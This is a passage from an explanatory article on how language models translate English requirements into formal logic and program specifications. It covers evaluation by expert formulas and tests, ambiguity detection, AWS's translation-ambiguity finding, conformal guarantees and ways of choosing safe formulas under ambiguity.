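where a means that a certain automatic control mode is selected, e and h stand for the two conditions, and p means that override is permitted. The formula requires override to be available when neither condition applies, but it doesn't forbid override when one does. A system that always permits override therefore satisfies it. The models also struggled with a rule that only the person who started a call may talk and everyone else may only listen. Many formulas covered either the talker or the listeners, and only 27% were correct. By contrast, all 30 attempts were correct for a requirement to keep retrying a connection until one of several things happens, although Newcomb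 and Ochoa had rated it as hard. Its wording closely follows the structure of the formula.

They also measured how often a model wrote the same formula across five attempts. The score is the share of the ten possible pairs of attempts in which the formulas match. A model that writes one formula three times and another twice has four matching pairs, so it scores 0.4. Scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.67. GPT 5.2 scored lowest despite being the most accurate, partly because the measure counts equivalent formulas as different if their structure differs. So a score of 0.37 doesn't mean that the model changed its interpretation 63% of the time.

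Rewording a sentence can also change the formula. In *LTLGUARD*, Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026) tested a tool built around small language models that run on local machines. In a set of requirements about requests and grants, the tool correctly translated "requests are not granted" as G¬granted. But it translated "no request shall be granted" as G¬request, which forbids anyone from making a request.

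Fifteen requirements are too few to distinguish between models with close scores. Newer models were available by late 2026, so the best current translators are probably more accurate than the ones tested.

### Who decides which formula is correct?

Most tests of this kind compare each translation with one formula written by an expert, so another legitimate reading of the sentence counts as an error. Cosler and colleagues scored their interactive translation tool, nl2spec, this way on 36 difficult sentences.

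Andresel and colleagues ran their own tool on the same 36 sentences. It scored 50.0% when they accepted only the expert's reading, and 63.9% (five more sentences) when they also accepted plausible alternatives. They conclude that strict scoring may understate how useful a translator is.

But researchers also have to decide which alternatives are plausible, and this can excuse real mistakes. In a separate experiment, Andresel and colleagues list three sentences as ambiguous because the tool's formula was defensible but not the expected one:

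| Sentence | The tool's formula | A competing formula |
|---|---|---|
| The system shall eventually reach a safe state. | F safe | G F safe |
| p and q should not be both true. | ¬(p ∧ q) | G¬(p ∧ q) |
| After p, always q. | G(p → X G q) | G(p → G q) |

The third sentence is ambiguous because "after p" may or may not include the step at which p happens. For the first, the tool's formula is arguably better than the expected answer, G F safe, because nothing in the sentence requires the system to keep returning to a safe state. The tool's formula for the second is harder to defend. It rules out p and q being true together only at step 0, and hardly anyone would write a requirement about that step alone, so it looks more like the students' mistake of leaving out G.

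One of the 36 sentences, "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually", shows how arbitrary a single correct answer can be. The expert's formula, G(¬(a ∧ b) → F c), requires c whenever at least one of a and b is false. The tool wrote G((¬a ∧ ¬b) → F c), which requires c only when both are false, and most people would probably read the sentence that way. A trace where a is always true and b and c are always false satisfies the tool's formula but violates the expert's.

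The tool looks up similar sentences with known translations before it answers. When its collection included a near-copy of this sentence, paired with the kind of formula the expert wrote, it gave the expected answer. Of the 36 test sentences, 15 had the same structure as a sentence in the collection. With those examples available, the strict score rose to 75.0% and the lenient score to 77.8%, so the gap between them shrank from five sentences to one. Some of that improvement probably came from copying the expert's conventions rather than understanding English better.

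Perfect accuracy was impossible because one of the sentences reads "a must always hold, but if is exceeds, it allow two timestamps to recover", and Andresel and colleagues couldn't work out what it meant even with the expert's formula.

### Testing a specification with examples

Comparison with one expert formula is especially awkward for programs, because a specification that is partly right but misses one condition gets no credit. Proving that two complicated specifications are equivalent is also often very hard. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) proposed using tests instead to measure soundness and completeness. Let T be a set of tests, each consisting of an input i and a correct output o, and let φ(i, o) mean that the specification accepts o for i.

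- φ is sound on T if φ(i, o) is true for every test in T.
- To measure completeness, a program changes the correct outputs into wrong ones. The score is the number of wrong outputs that φ rejects, divided by the number tried.

Soundness and completeness are useful only together. A specification that accepts everything is sound but has a completeness score of 0, while one that rejects everything has a completeness score of 1 but isn't sound.

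GPT-4 wrote the faulty specification for common elements, which reviewers had labelled "strong". It requires every element of the result to be in both lists and forbids repeats. One test uses the lists [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], whose common elements are 4 and 5. The corrected specification requires an element to be in the result if and only if it is in both lists.

| Output | Original specification | Corrected specification |
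|---|---|---|
| [4, 5] | accepts | accepts |
| [4] | accepts | rejects |
| [ ] | accepts | rejects |
| [6] | rejects | rejects |

The original specification is sound on this test, but Lahiri's tool gave it a completeness score of only 0.6. With few exceptions, specifications that reviewers had labelled strong scored above 0.66 and those labelled weak scored below it. Among the 64 specifications it could check, the tool revealed at least two others that were weak despite being labelled strong. One was for finding the largest difference between two numbers in a list. It required only that the result be at least as large as every difference, so a program that always returns a very large number could satisfy it.

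The completeness score depends on which wrong outputs the program tries. Lahiri's tool made simple changes, such as dropping an element from a list or adding a random one, and tried at most five per test. In the later paper on intent formalization, Lahiri notes that the changes should resemble mistakes people and AI systems make.

A few specifications labelled strong failed the soundness check because someone had copied a test incorrectly. In one case, the test gave the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125.

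Tests don't avoid the problem of alternative readings, because whoever writes the expected outputs chooses a reading. For "remove duplicates", GPT-4 wrote a specification that keeps one copy of each number, but the tests required removing every copy of a repeated number. Lahiri's tool marked the specification as incorrect, which is right only if the tests reflect what the user meant.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, applied a stricter version of this idea, called COINS, to 164 programming problems. A specification passed if it accepted all the correct outputs (about 756 per problem on average) and no model could prove that it accepted any of ten wrong ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote passing specifications for 28% of the problems, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so for about 1%.

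Those low scores are weak evidence of how many specifications were wrong. A language model had to prove that each specification accepted each correct output, and a failure might mean only that the model couldn't find a proof. When Yang and colleagues ran this test on specifications that experts had written and reviewed, the best model completed the proofs for only 30% of them. A score of 28% is therefore close to the highest that any specifications could have received with that model.

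### Would two people write the same formula?

Some disagreement with an expert is unavoidable if competent people working separately often write different formulas for the same text. The survey of conditionals by Fischbach and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often this would happen, because each combination of answers corresponds to a different LTL formula. For one sentence with "when", two randomly chosen respondents would have agreed on the timing about 31% of the time. That figure doesn't account for any mistakes they would have made in writing the formulas.

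Expert discussion can produce much more agreement. In *Expressing High-Level Scientific Claims with Formal Semantics* (2021), four participants marked which formalizations of 25 scientific claims they thought were best and which contained mistakes.

| Level of agreement | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| all four agreed on a best formalization | 2 claims (8%) | 21 claims (84%) |
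| three agreed and the fourth saw no mistake | 12 claims (48%) | 3 claims (12%) |

Before discussion, the participants could at least agree on a formalization without mistakes for another 36% of the claims. This suggests that they often disagreed about which acceptable version was best, rather than about what the claim meant. They may have agreed more after discussion because they understood better, but some may also have given way to a confident colleague.

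Lawyers face the same difficulty when governments want to publish laws as code. Witt, Huggins and colleagues studied this in a two-week experiment in which legally trained people encoded Australian legislation. They reported early results in *Converting copyright legislation into machine-executable code* (2021). In a fuller account, *Encoding legislation* (2023), they found that checking the code for correct use of the programming language and its conventions could make different people's versions significantly more similar. However, people who follow the same conventions can still misinterpret the law in the same way.

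Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti asked 52 programmers to automate enforcement of a speed limit. Each programmer worked alone on a program to issue mock tickets for an hour-long recorded drive, according to Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog. The experiment showed that even such simple rules require unexpected consideration, according to Robohub. For instance, a programmer has to decide whether a driver who stays over the limit for a minute has committed one violation or sixty.

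Language models also formalize the same text in different ways. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) tested this on the numerical entry criteria in 96 clinical-trial documents, such as limits on age or blood pressure. For each document, language models wrote a specification and, separately, a program, and a verifier checked whether the two always gave the same answer. They matched for 59.3% of the documents when the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, wrote both. With the newer GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.4-mini, they matched for only 34.4%, and in 42.7% the two models had extracted contradictory limits.

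Most of the disagreement arose because the models interpreted the text differently. When Maji gave both models the same list of extracted facts, the program matched the specification on the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents. But the instructions also made some disagreement likely, because the first model was supposed to keep to the literal wording and the second to infer limits that the text only implied. For example, if a trial admits "adults", only the second model might add a minimum age of 18.

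## Can a translator tell that an instruction is ambiguous?

When two language models extract contradictory limits from the same clinical-trial document, as in Maji's experiment, either the document is ambiguous or a model has made a mistake. A translator that warns people about ambiguity has to distinguish these cases, usually using only the text and some candidate formulas.

The most direct method is to ask a language model what a sentence could mean. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) tested this with AmbiEnt, a collection of 1,645 examples annotated by linguists. Human judges accepted 32% of the interpretations GPT-4 wrote, compared with 90% of those in the collection.

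A small test from 2026 had better results, though its sentences were much more uniform. Fushimi and colleagues gave ChatGPT five ambiguous robot instructions that had 14 readings between them, and it found 11. One instruction told the robot to reach B within 10 seconds, and then C within 15 seconds, while avoiding A. ChatGPT returned two formulas for it, which is the right number, but neither was a reading of the sentence. One of them was

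F≤10 (b ∧ F≤15 (c ∧ G≤15 ¬a)),

which makes the robot avoid A for 15 seconds after it has reached C and lets it cross A on the way there. So a translator can be right that a sentence is ambiguous and still offer the user two wrong options.

### Keeping every parse

Fushimi and colleagues' method starts with a grammatical parser, which returns up to 40 ways of combining the words of an instruction, each with a score. Fixed templates then turn phrases into logic. For example, "reach B" becomes an F formula, "avoid A" becomes a G formula with a negation, and "while" becomes ∧. Each parse determines how the templates fit together, which gives one formula per parse. Finally, the program discards incomplete formulas, rewrites the rest in a standard form, merges identical ones and adds their scores.

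Because every parse uses the same templates, any two formulas left after merging must come from different ways of bracketing the sentence. A warning from this system therefore comes from an ambiguity in the English. On the 12 test instructions, the system found every reading that the researchers had identified by hand and no others.

Its scores are less informative. They come from a general-purpose parser, and this is how it scored three of the ambiguous instructions:

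| Instruction, ending "while avoiding A" | Avoid A only for C | Avoid A throughout |
|---|---|---|
| reach B or C within 10 seconds | 68% | 32% |
| reach B within 10 seconds or C within 15 | 86% | 14% |
| reach B within 10 seconds and then C within 15 | 99% | 1% |

A system that dropped candidates below 5% would treat the last instruction as clear. But someone who wants a robot to avoid A on the way from B to C may well want it to avoid A on the way to B too. The parser scores grammatical structures and has no information about what A is or why anyone would avoid it.

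The method also needs explicit time limits, and its templates handle little beyond reaching, avoiding, sequences and alternatives. Parsing mistakes carry over into the formulas. The method can't detect an ambiguity inside a template, such as how long "while avoiding A" lasts.

A grammar can also check formulas that a language model has written. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) uses a large hand-built grammar of English to derive a sentence's readings in first-order logic, the logic of "every" and "some". In "Every student saw a teacher with a telescope", the telescope may belong to the teacher or be what the students looked through, and there may be one teacher or several. These two choices give four readings. A solver, a program that decides logical questions automatically, tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of them. The system certifies a formula that matches a reading,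 rejects one only after checking every reading and finding no match, and otherwise gives no verdict.

When it does give a verdict, it is almost always right, but a certificate means only that the formula matches at least one reading of the sentence. If the students saw different teachers and the model wrote the formula for a single teacher, the formula still passes. The list of readings could also be used to flag ambiguous sentences, but Clark and Katz use it to avoid rejecting legitimate translations. They cite audits in which up to 48% of sentences in translation datasets had more than one legitimate formula.

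### Amazon's "translation ambiguous" finding

Hand-built grammars and templates limit what a user can write, whereas language models accept almost any text. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests a chatbot's answers against a company's written rules. The service detects ambiguity by comparing translations from several models.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a company that offers parental leave to full-time employees who have worked there for more than 12 months. An employee writes that they work full time and have been there for 18 months, and a chatbot replies that they are eligible. The correct translation has the premises isFullTime = true and tenureMonths = 18, and the claim eligibleForParentalLeave = true. Several models translate the exchange separately, and a solver compares the results.

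In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues explain that the service's confidence in a claim C, given premises P, is the share of translations that entail P → C without contradicting P. The second condition matters because a translation that contradicts P would entail P → C for any C. If two of three models translate the answer as "eligible" and the third as "not eligible", the scores are 2/3 and 1/3.

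By default, all three translations must agree. If they don't, the service returns a finding called TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS, with up to two competing interpretations and up to two scenarios that show how they differ. A scenario assigns a value to each variable and fits only one of the interpretations, much as a distinguishing trace satisfies only one of two temporal formulas.

The solver compares the translations themselves as well as the verdicts they lead to. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) shows why this matters with an example in which a translator writes < instead of >. Both versions can be satisfiable, so a solver that checks only satisfiability returns the same result for each.

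An and colleagues tested the service on 1,689 statements, of which 1,131 followed from the rules and 558 did not:

| Agreement required | Valid statements approved | Invalid statements approved |
|---|---|---|
| none (a single translation) | 317 | 27 |
| two of three translations | 191 | 14 |
| all three translations | 169 | 10 |

Requiring full agreement prevented 17 wrong approvals but lost 148 correct ones, nearly nine for each mistake avoided. A bank might accept that trade, since a wrong approval could be expensive and a person can review whatever isn't approved. These are counts of approvals, not ambiguous sentences, so we can't tell from them how many of the disagreements came from the English.

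Many probably didn't. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* lists common causes of the finding:

| Text | Competing translations | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| "2 years of service" | tenureMonths = 24, or monthsOfService = 24 | two variables for one thing |
| "2 years" | tenureMonths = 2, or tenureMonths = 24 | no instruction to convert years to months |
| "5%" | interestRate = 5, or interestRate = 0.05 | no stated number format |
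| "Can they take leave?" | different types of employee | unclear "they" |

Only "Can they take leave?" is ambiguous to a reader. The other disagreements are about how to represent a clear meaning, like the three vocabularies for "every student passed some exam". AWS advises developers to merge variables or describe them better in those cases, and to ask the user when the text itself is unclear. The finding's name is accurate if read literally, because AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckFinding* describes it as an ambiguity in the translation that makes continuing the check unsound.

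### Ten samples that agree

Sampling a single model several times has the same weakness. If a model mistranslates an unambiguous sentence 10% of the time, independently on each attempt, the chance that ten attempts include at least one wrong formula is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A system that treats any disagreement as ambiguity would wrongly flag about two-thirds of these sentences. Ignoring a few differing outputs would reduce the false alarms, but the system would also miss readings that the model rarely produces.

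The opposite mistake, in which the samples agree even though the instruction is ambiguous, is harder to notice. Suppose that two-thirds of the people who ask a program to "remove duplicates" want it to keep one copy of each number, and a third want it to drop every repeated number. The model writes the "keep one copy" formula 97% of the time, whoever is asking. The probability that all ten samples express that formula is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. When they do, the system reports complete agreement on a formula that is wrong for a third of these users.

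The variation among samples depends on how often the model writes each formula, not on how many users want each reading. If the samples split two to one, as the users do, all ten would agree less than 2% of the time, since (2/3)¹⁰ + (1/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.017. If the model writes another formula in only 3% of its attempts, a hundred samples would include one 95% of the time. If it never writes one, more samples won't help. Finding the other reading in a sample also doesn't show that a third of users want it.

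In this example, the solver correctly finds that the ten formulas are equivalent, but they are not ten independent interpretations of what the user meant. Using different models helps to the extent that they tend to interpret instructions differently. Models trained on similar text may well favor the same reading.

### Translating back, or into another notation

A more independent check is to translate the formula back into English. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett have a model do this and formalize the new English text, then test whether the two formulas are equivalent. However, the new text can be as ambiguous as the original, and a model biased toward one reading will probably choose it both times.

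The description can also hide a difference between formulas. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a programmer writes that after an insertion into a list, the value at the chosen index "will be the inserted element". Two candidate formulas differ only when that element is null, because evaluating one of them then causes an error. A model described the faulty candidate as requiring the element at that index to equal the inserted one, and a model judge gave both candidates a perfect score. Running the code on test inputs exposed the difference.

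Liu and colleagues therefore combine the judge's score with tests, and keep both the most likely formula that the code passes and the most likely one that it fails. Keeping only the formula that the code passes would assume the code is right. With a fairly small model, their method raised the share of returned formulas that were correct from 75% to 91.6% on one dataset and from 64% to 85% on another.

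Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, change the formal notation instead. They start from a case where choosing the most common specification fails. The task is to find the largest position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or to return −1 if there is none. The correct specification appeared in five of 30 samples. The most common one appeared in eight, and it also allowed −1 when such a position exists. For [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], counting positions from 0, it accepts both 1, the right answer, and −1.

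Their program cuts the model's first attempts into fragments and builds two artificial notations from them. Both notations can express all of those attempts, but their formulas are structured differently, so a model can't translate between them just by swapping symbols. The model then writes the specification separately in each notation, and the system accepts it only if a solver proves that two of the resulting versions are equivalent. They hope that a mistake the model makes easily in one notation will be harder to make in the other.

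Dai and colleagues used two collections of programming problems to compare this with voting. They counted a specification as correct if it accepted every correct output and rejected every faulty program they tested. The accuracy figures here are for GPT-5.4 mini, and the coverage figures combine three model settings.

| | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted specifications that were correct, voting | 36% | 26% |
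| Accepted specifications that were correct, two notations | 44% | 50% |
| Tasks with an accepted specification, voting | 73% | 49% |
| Tasks with an accepted specification, two notations | 30% | 9% |
| Tasks where any first attempt was correct | 39% | 13% |

Voting led the system to accept specifications for far more tasks than the model had solved, so many of those specifications had to be wrong. The new notations made the system more cautious, but 56% of the specifications it accepted from GPT-5.4 mini on HumanEval+ and 50% on LiveCodeBench were still wrong or close to it. Errors also remained correlated. On HumanEval+, two wrong specifications were wrong in the same way 25% of the time in ordinary notation and 22% of the time across the new notations. On LiveCodeBench, the rate fell from 10% to 6%.

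One task shows how much the notation can affect which reading a model uses. The task is to determine whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word, and the instruction doesn't specify the answer when the word to be rotated is empty. In ordinary notation, 13 of 22 valid specifications required "true" in that case and two required "false". Eight of ten required "false" in one of the new notations, and all ten required "true" in the other.

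Anyone who sampled in only one of the new notations would have seen strong agreement and had little reason to suspect a problem. The case shows that a model can be consistent because of the notation rather than because the sentence is clear. Dai and colleagues found it by hand, so it doesn't show how often a change of notation exposes ambiguity.

### Letting a model judge the traces

Another approach has a model assess individual behaviours, or traces, instead of whole formulas. *NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) uses two language models, each at a low and a high setting of randomness, to write four candidate formulas. A program converts each formula into an automaton, a machine that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. It then finds traces that only one candidate accepts, and traces that one candidate accepts and another rejects. A language model judges whether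 the instruction allows each trace. The models that wrote the formulas use these judgements to revise them, and the cycle repeats until the candidates are close enough.

The instruction "First go to A, then proceed to B and stay there" can be translated into a strict or a lenient formula. The lenient formula allows the robot to pass through B before it reaches A, and the strict one doesn't. The expected answers in existing test collections consistently allow this. Saha and colleagues argue that they shouldn't, because a speaker who didn't care about the order would have no reason to say "first". They removed 60 of 193 sentences (31%) from two collections because the strict and lenient interpretations give different formulas for them.

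| Test collection | Ordinary prompting | With trace judging |
|---|---|---|
| robot instructions, all | 86.2% | 87.8% |
| robot instructions, disputed ones removed | 93.4% | 96.4% |
| synthetic sentences, all | 76.5% | 75.8% |
| synthetic sentences, disputed ones removed | 97.4% | 100% |

Judging traces helped a little on the remaining sentences but not on the full set of synthetic ones, where the disputed interpretations matter most. A judge that takes "first" strictly will always reject the early visit to B, and the test will always mark the resulting formula as wrong.

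Generators can also agree on a formula for an ambiguous instruction, in which case comparing their outputs misses the ambiguity. Among 98 robot instructions, Saha and colleagues removed 14 as ambiguous about timing and reworded seven others in which a word such as "there" could refer to two places. The four generators wrote equivalent formulas for 85 of the 98 original instructions. They disagreed on only 13, so at least eight of the 21 ambiguous instructions produced no disagreement. The examples in the generators' prompts may have shown them which interpretation to use.

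Disagreement was far more common on real legal text. The four generators initially agreed on only 25% of 108 sections of Virginia's driving code, which average 273 words. After rounds of judging and revision, the candidates converged for 107 sections. One of those formulas was trivially true. For each of the other 106, human reviewers looked at one trace that the formula forbids, and in 89 cases they agreed that the law forbids it too. A correct formula must pass this check, but the check is fairly weak, because a formula can forbid that trace correctly and still get many others wrong.

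Convergence also removes the evidence of ambiguity. A section that began with four incompatible formulas ends with one, and the system doesn't warn the user that the interpretations differed. The disputed traces would be worth keeping for a lawyer to review. If all the generators agree at the start, the process stops without judging any traces. Saha and colleagues chose this design because they found that the generators were much more likely to all be right than to all make the same mistake.

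Generators can also agree because their vocabulary can't express the differences between possible readings. The law on aggressive driving covers speeding, following too closely and several other offences, but the formula, G¬ego_aggressive_driving, represents them all with a single proposition. AWS warns of a similar problem with the statement "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the rules have no variable for whether a note is genuine, the service might approve the statement. The service does list phrases it couldn't translate, which would probably include the fake note, so the list can reveal an omission that agreement between the models can't.

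### What a 95% guarantee covers

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a guarantee, which is stronger than a confidence score. The user chooses a success rate, such as 95%, and the method is guaranteed to translate at least that share of new instructions correctly, on average. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that relies on examples with known answers to decide when a system's confidence is high enough for it to act alone.

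The system builds an LTL formula one piece (an operator or proposition) at a time. At each step, it samples the next piece from a language model ten times and records how often each answer appears. Before using the system, the researchers collect instructions labelled with correct formulas and run two language models on each one. They find the step at which either model gave the correct piece least often, and the instruction's difficulty score is 1 minus that frequency. For example, if the correct piece appeared in only four of ten answers at that step, the score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

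Suppose there are 200 labelled instructions and the target is 95%. The cutoff is the 191st lowest score, because 201 × 0.95 is 190.95, which rounds up to 191. If that score is 0.7, the system will keep every piece that appears in at least three of ten answers.

To translate a new instruction, the system collects the pieces that meet this cutoff. If only one does, the system adds it to the formula. If several do, the system queries the second model and keeps only the pieces on both models' lists. If several still remain, it prompts the user to choose. The translation counts as a failure if no correct piece remains.

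The guarantee follows from a ranking argument. If the new instruction comes from the same source as the 200 labelled ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 201 scores, so the chance that it is no higher than the cutoff is at least 191/201, just over 95%. When the score is no higher than the cutoff, both models gave the correct piece often enough at every step that the system either adds it automatically or includes it among the user's options. The argument also assumes that the user picks the correct option when shown it, which may be optimistic for someone choosing between temporal operators.

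In tests with GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3, the method came close to its targets or exceeded them:

| Target | Translated correctly | Instructions that needed the user's help |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% |

At the 99% target, the system without the second model needed the user's help for 36.5% of instructions. The second model therefore replaced most of the questions to the user. This saves time when the first model is uncertain only about how to write a formula. But if the instruction is ambiguous and both models choose the same reading, the user never learns that another reading was possible.

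In these results, a translation that picks one reading of an ambiguous instruction counts as correct if the label uses the same reading. Sundarsingh and colleagues give an example in which a robot must avoid region 5 until it reaches street 4 "while delivering" a pass from a house to an office. Let r mean being in region 5, s being in street 4, and D the whole delivery. They labelled the instruction (¬r U s) ∧ D, which lets the robot make the delivery before it reaches the street. The other reading, ¬r U (s ∧ D), requires the whole delivery to happen from the time the robot reaches the street onward. They acknowledge both readings are possible, but treat the second formula as an error because it isn't what they meant.

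A user who did mean that will get the wrong formula, even though the translation counts towards the 95%. Sundarsingh and colleagues state that the guarantee holds only for the distribution of instructions and answers that the labelled examples come from, and they describe this case as a change in that distribution.

Even with the right labels, the 95% target is an average over instructions, so the failures can fall mostly on ambiguous ones. If 4% of instructions are ambiguous, the system can get all of them wrong and still meet its target by translating the rest correctly. Calibrating the system separately for each person would bring the labels closer to what that person means, but each person would have to supply at least 19 of their own instructions for a 95% target, or 99 for a 99% target, each with a formula they had checked against what they meant.

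## Can a system act safely without knowing which reading was meant?

A system that has found several readings of an instruction doesn't always need to know which one the user meant. If some behaviour satisfies every reading, the system can choose that behaviour.

For "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A", the stricter formula, which forbids A whatever the destination, entails the looser one, so a planner that obeys the stricter formula satisfies both. But it must reject every route through A, as Fushimi and colleagues point out, including a quick route to B that the user might have been happy with. If every route that is fast enough crosses A, the planner has no plan, although the looser formula would have allowed one.

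If the list contains a repeated number, no output satisfies both readings of "remove duplicates". Adding detail to the instruction doesn't necessarily resolve the ambiguity. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) discusses a version of the task that also requires the program to preserve the order of the remaining elements, but the two programs it compares still return different outputs.

When readings conflict, a system can weigh them by how likely they are. Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, had a robot plan with a set of LTL formulas, each with a probability of being the correct one. They compared four goals:

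- satisfy the most likely formula
- satisfy as many formulas as possible
- satisfy formulas with the largest total probability, which they call minimum regret
- drop the least likely formulas, up to a chosen level of risk, and apply minimum regret to the rest.

These goals can conflict. Suppose two formulas, with probabilities of 5% and 15%, require the robot to stay out of a place, and a third, with a probability of 80%, requires it to go there. The robot satisfies the most formulas by staying out, but minimizes regret by going in.

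Shah and colleagues also had a robot set a table with eight objects, three of which had to be stacked in a fixed order. The robot had 25 candidate formulas, and the correct one was the fourth most likely. The most likely formula lacked an ordering constraint, and a robot that followed it failed in 10,080 of 20,000 simulated runs. A robot that used minimum regret failed in three runs. One that considered only the three most likely formulas, none of them correct, failed in 13, presumably because those formulas together covered most of the true constraints. Caution made the robot's behavior less varied. Of the 6,720 valid orders, it used 1,962 under minimum regret and 4,882 with the three formulas.

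The last two goals depend on good probabilities. The table-setting robot inferred them from demonstrations, but a translator's scores may be much less meaningful, like those of the parser that gave a 1% score to avoiding A throughout a trip to B and then C.

### When stricter is not safer

When one candidate entails all the others, a system that satisfies it satisfies them all, but may still not do what the engineer intended. In the hardware example "signal READY holds", that candidate is G READY, which requires the signal to stay on forever, and the engineer probably didn't want that. A single faulty candidate can cause similar problems, because a system that satisfies every candidate also satisfies the translator's mistakes.

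The strictest formula may also be impossible to guarantee. Suppose a robot is told to wait in the lobby until the courier arrives. Satisfying the strong reading of "until", l U c, would also satisfy the weak one, but the strong reading requires the courier to arrive, and no controller can ensure that. The extreme case is the formula False, which entails every other formula but can't be satisfied by any behaviour.

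Strict rules can also forbid the right action. G locked is stricter than the version that lets the door open during a fire, so a system that chooses the stricter formula will keep people inside a burning building.

Whether strictness helps also depends on who is using the formula. The robot's planner can safely obey the stricter reading of "while avoiding A". But a technician working in area A should count only on what both readings guarantee, and the looser reading lets the robot cross A on its way to B. If the technician assumed the stricter reading and the planner followed the looser one, the robot could hit the technician even though both readings were legitimate.

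### Formulas to enforce and formulas to rely on

*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) bases a method on this difference. Here, s is a formula for what the statement means, ctx is a formula for the context, and ⊨ means "entails".

A formula φ that a system will enforce should be sufficient for the statement:

φ ∧ ctx ⊨ s.

Anything that passes the check then satisfies the statement. A formula φ that someone will rely on should be necessary:

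s ∧ ctx ⊨ φ.

It then adds nothing that the statement doesn't guarantee. Neither formula has to be equivalent to s, so both can be safe even while the exact meaning is uncertain.

False is sufficient for any statement and True is necessary for any statement, so both are safe in this sense but useless. The method therefore looks for the weakest sufficient formulas and the strongest necessary ones.

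### One question for each step

A language model writes several candidate formulas. A solver then merges equivalent formulas and determines which of the remaining ones entail others. The result is an entailment graph with an edge from u to v whenever u is strictly stronger than v. The method also adds False as the strongest formula and True as the weakest. The graph does not depend on the context, so the same graph works for every context.

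To find formulas to enforce, a search starts at False and moves towards weaker formulas. Suppose it has reached a sufficient formula u, and v is a weaker candidate. Each situation that v allows is either one that u already allows or one of the extra cases described by v ∧ ¬u. So v is sufficient exactly when the extra cases are acceptable:

(v ∧ ¬u) ∧ ctx ⊨ s.

The task is to find a formula for s, so there isn't one yet to check against. A language model therefore reads the statement and its context in English and judges whether all the extra cases satisfy the statement. If it judges that they do, the search moves on to v.

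To find formulas to rely on, another search starts at True and moves towards stronger formulas. Suppose the statement guarantees v, and u is a stronger candidate. Since u is equivalent to v ∧ (v → u), the statement guarantees u exactly when it also guarantees the part that u adds:

s ∧ ctx ⊨ (v → u).

The language model judges this too. Either search can end with several formulas, none of which entails another. Acar and Goldweber join the sufficient ones with "or" to form φ↓, and the necessary ones with "and" to form φ↑. The statement's meaning lies between the two, and the gap is what they call the ambiguity residue:

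Amb = φ↑ ∧ ¬φ↓ ∧ ctx.

Any situation the context allows then falls into one of three groups. Situations that satisfy φ↓ satisfy the statement, and those that violate φ↑ violate it. The rest form the residue, where the candidates don't determine whether a situation is acceptable. If the residue is empty, φ↓ and φ↑ both match the statement exactly in that context. When the model's judgements are all correct, adding candidates or context can shrink the residue but never enlarge it.

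Acar and Goldweber call a statement ambiguous whenever its residue is not empty. This definition covers more than statements with two distinct readings, because the residue can also contain cases that the words leave open or that no candidate describes.

### "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated"

Their main example is a security rule with this wording. The candidates combine four conditions:

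| Symbol | Every request to the payment service … |
|---|---|
| T | uses mutual TLS, in which client and server show each other certificates |
| J | carries a signed token that authorizes payments |
| I | comes from a pre-approved network address |
| C | carries some valid credential, such as an API key, a token or a certificate |

The language model proposes T ∧ J, T ∧ I, T, and C. Both T ∧ J and T ∧ I entail T, and T entails C because a certificate is a credential.

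In one context, the service handles card payments on an open network, and some legitimate requests come from addresses outside any approved list. The service must also follow the card industry's security standard, which requires proof of authorization specifically for payments. The search for a formula to enforce skips T ∧ I, which contradicts the facts about the network, and considers T ∧ J, which the model accepts as sufficient. Weakening this to T would admit requests that have a certificate but no payment token. The model classifies these as violations of the standard, so the search stops at T ∧ J. In the search for what the statement guarantees, the model accepts C, then T, then T ∧ J. Both searches end at T ∧ J, so the context has removed the ambiguity.

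In the other context, the only fact is that regulations require at least two independent layers of authentication. T provides one layer, and T ∧ J and T ∧ I each provide two, so the search for formulas to enforce keeps both combinations. The search for formulas to rely on stops at T, because the statement requires a second layer but does not determine which one.

| | Card payments | Two layers required |
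|---|---|---|
| Enforce (φ↓) | T ∧ J | (T ∧ J) ∨ (T ∧ I) |
| Rely on (φ↑) | T ∧ J | T |
| Residue | empty | T ∧ ¬J ∧ ¬I ∧ ctx |

The residue for the second context describes services that use certificates on every request but don't use tokens on every request or approved addresses on every request. It raises the question of whether the second layer must be a token or an approved address, or whether any independent layer will do. The provider can deploy either of the two combinations in φ↓ now, without waiting for the answer.

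The residue also contains a case that this question doesn't address. ¬J means only that *some* request lacks a token, and ¬I that *some* request comes from an unapproved address, but these can be different requests. If half of a service's requests carry tokens and the other half come from approved addresses, every request has two layers, but φ↓ doesn't cover the service. Someone would have to ask separately whether such a mixture is acceptable.

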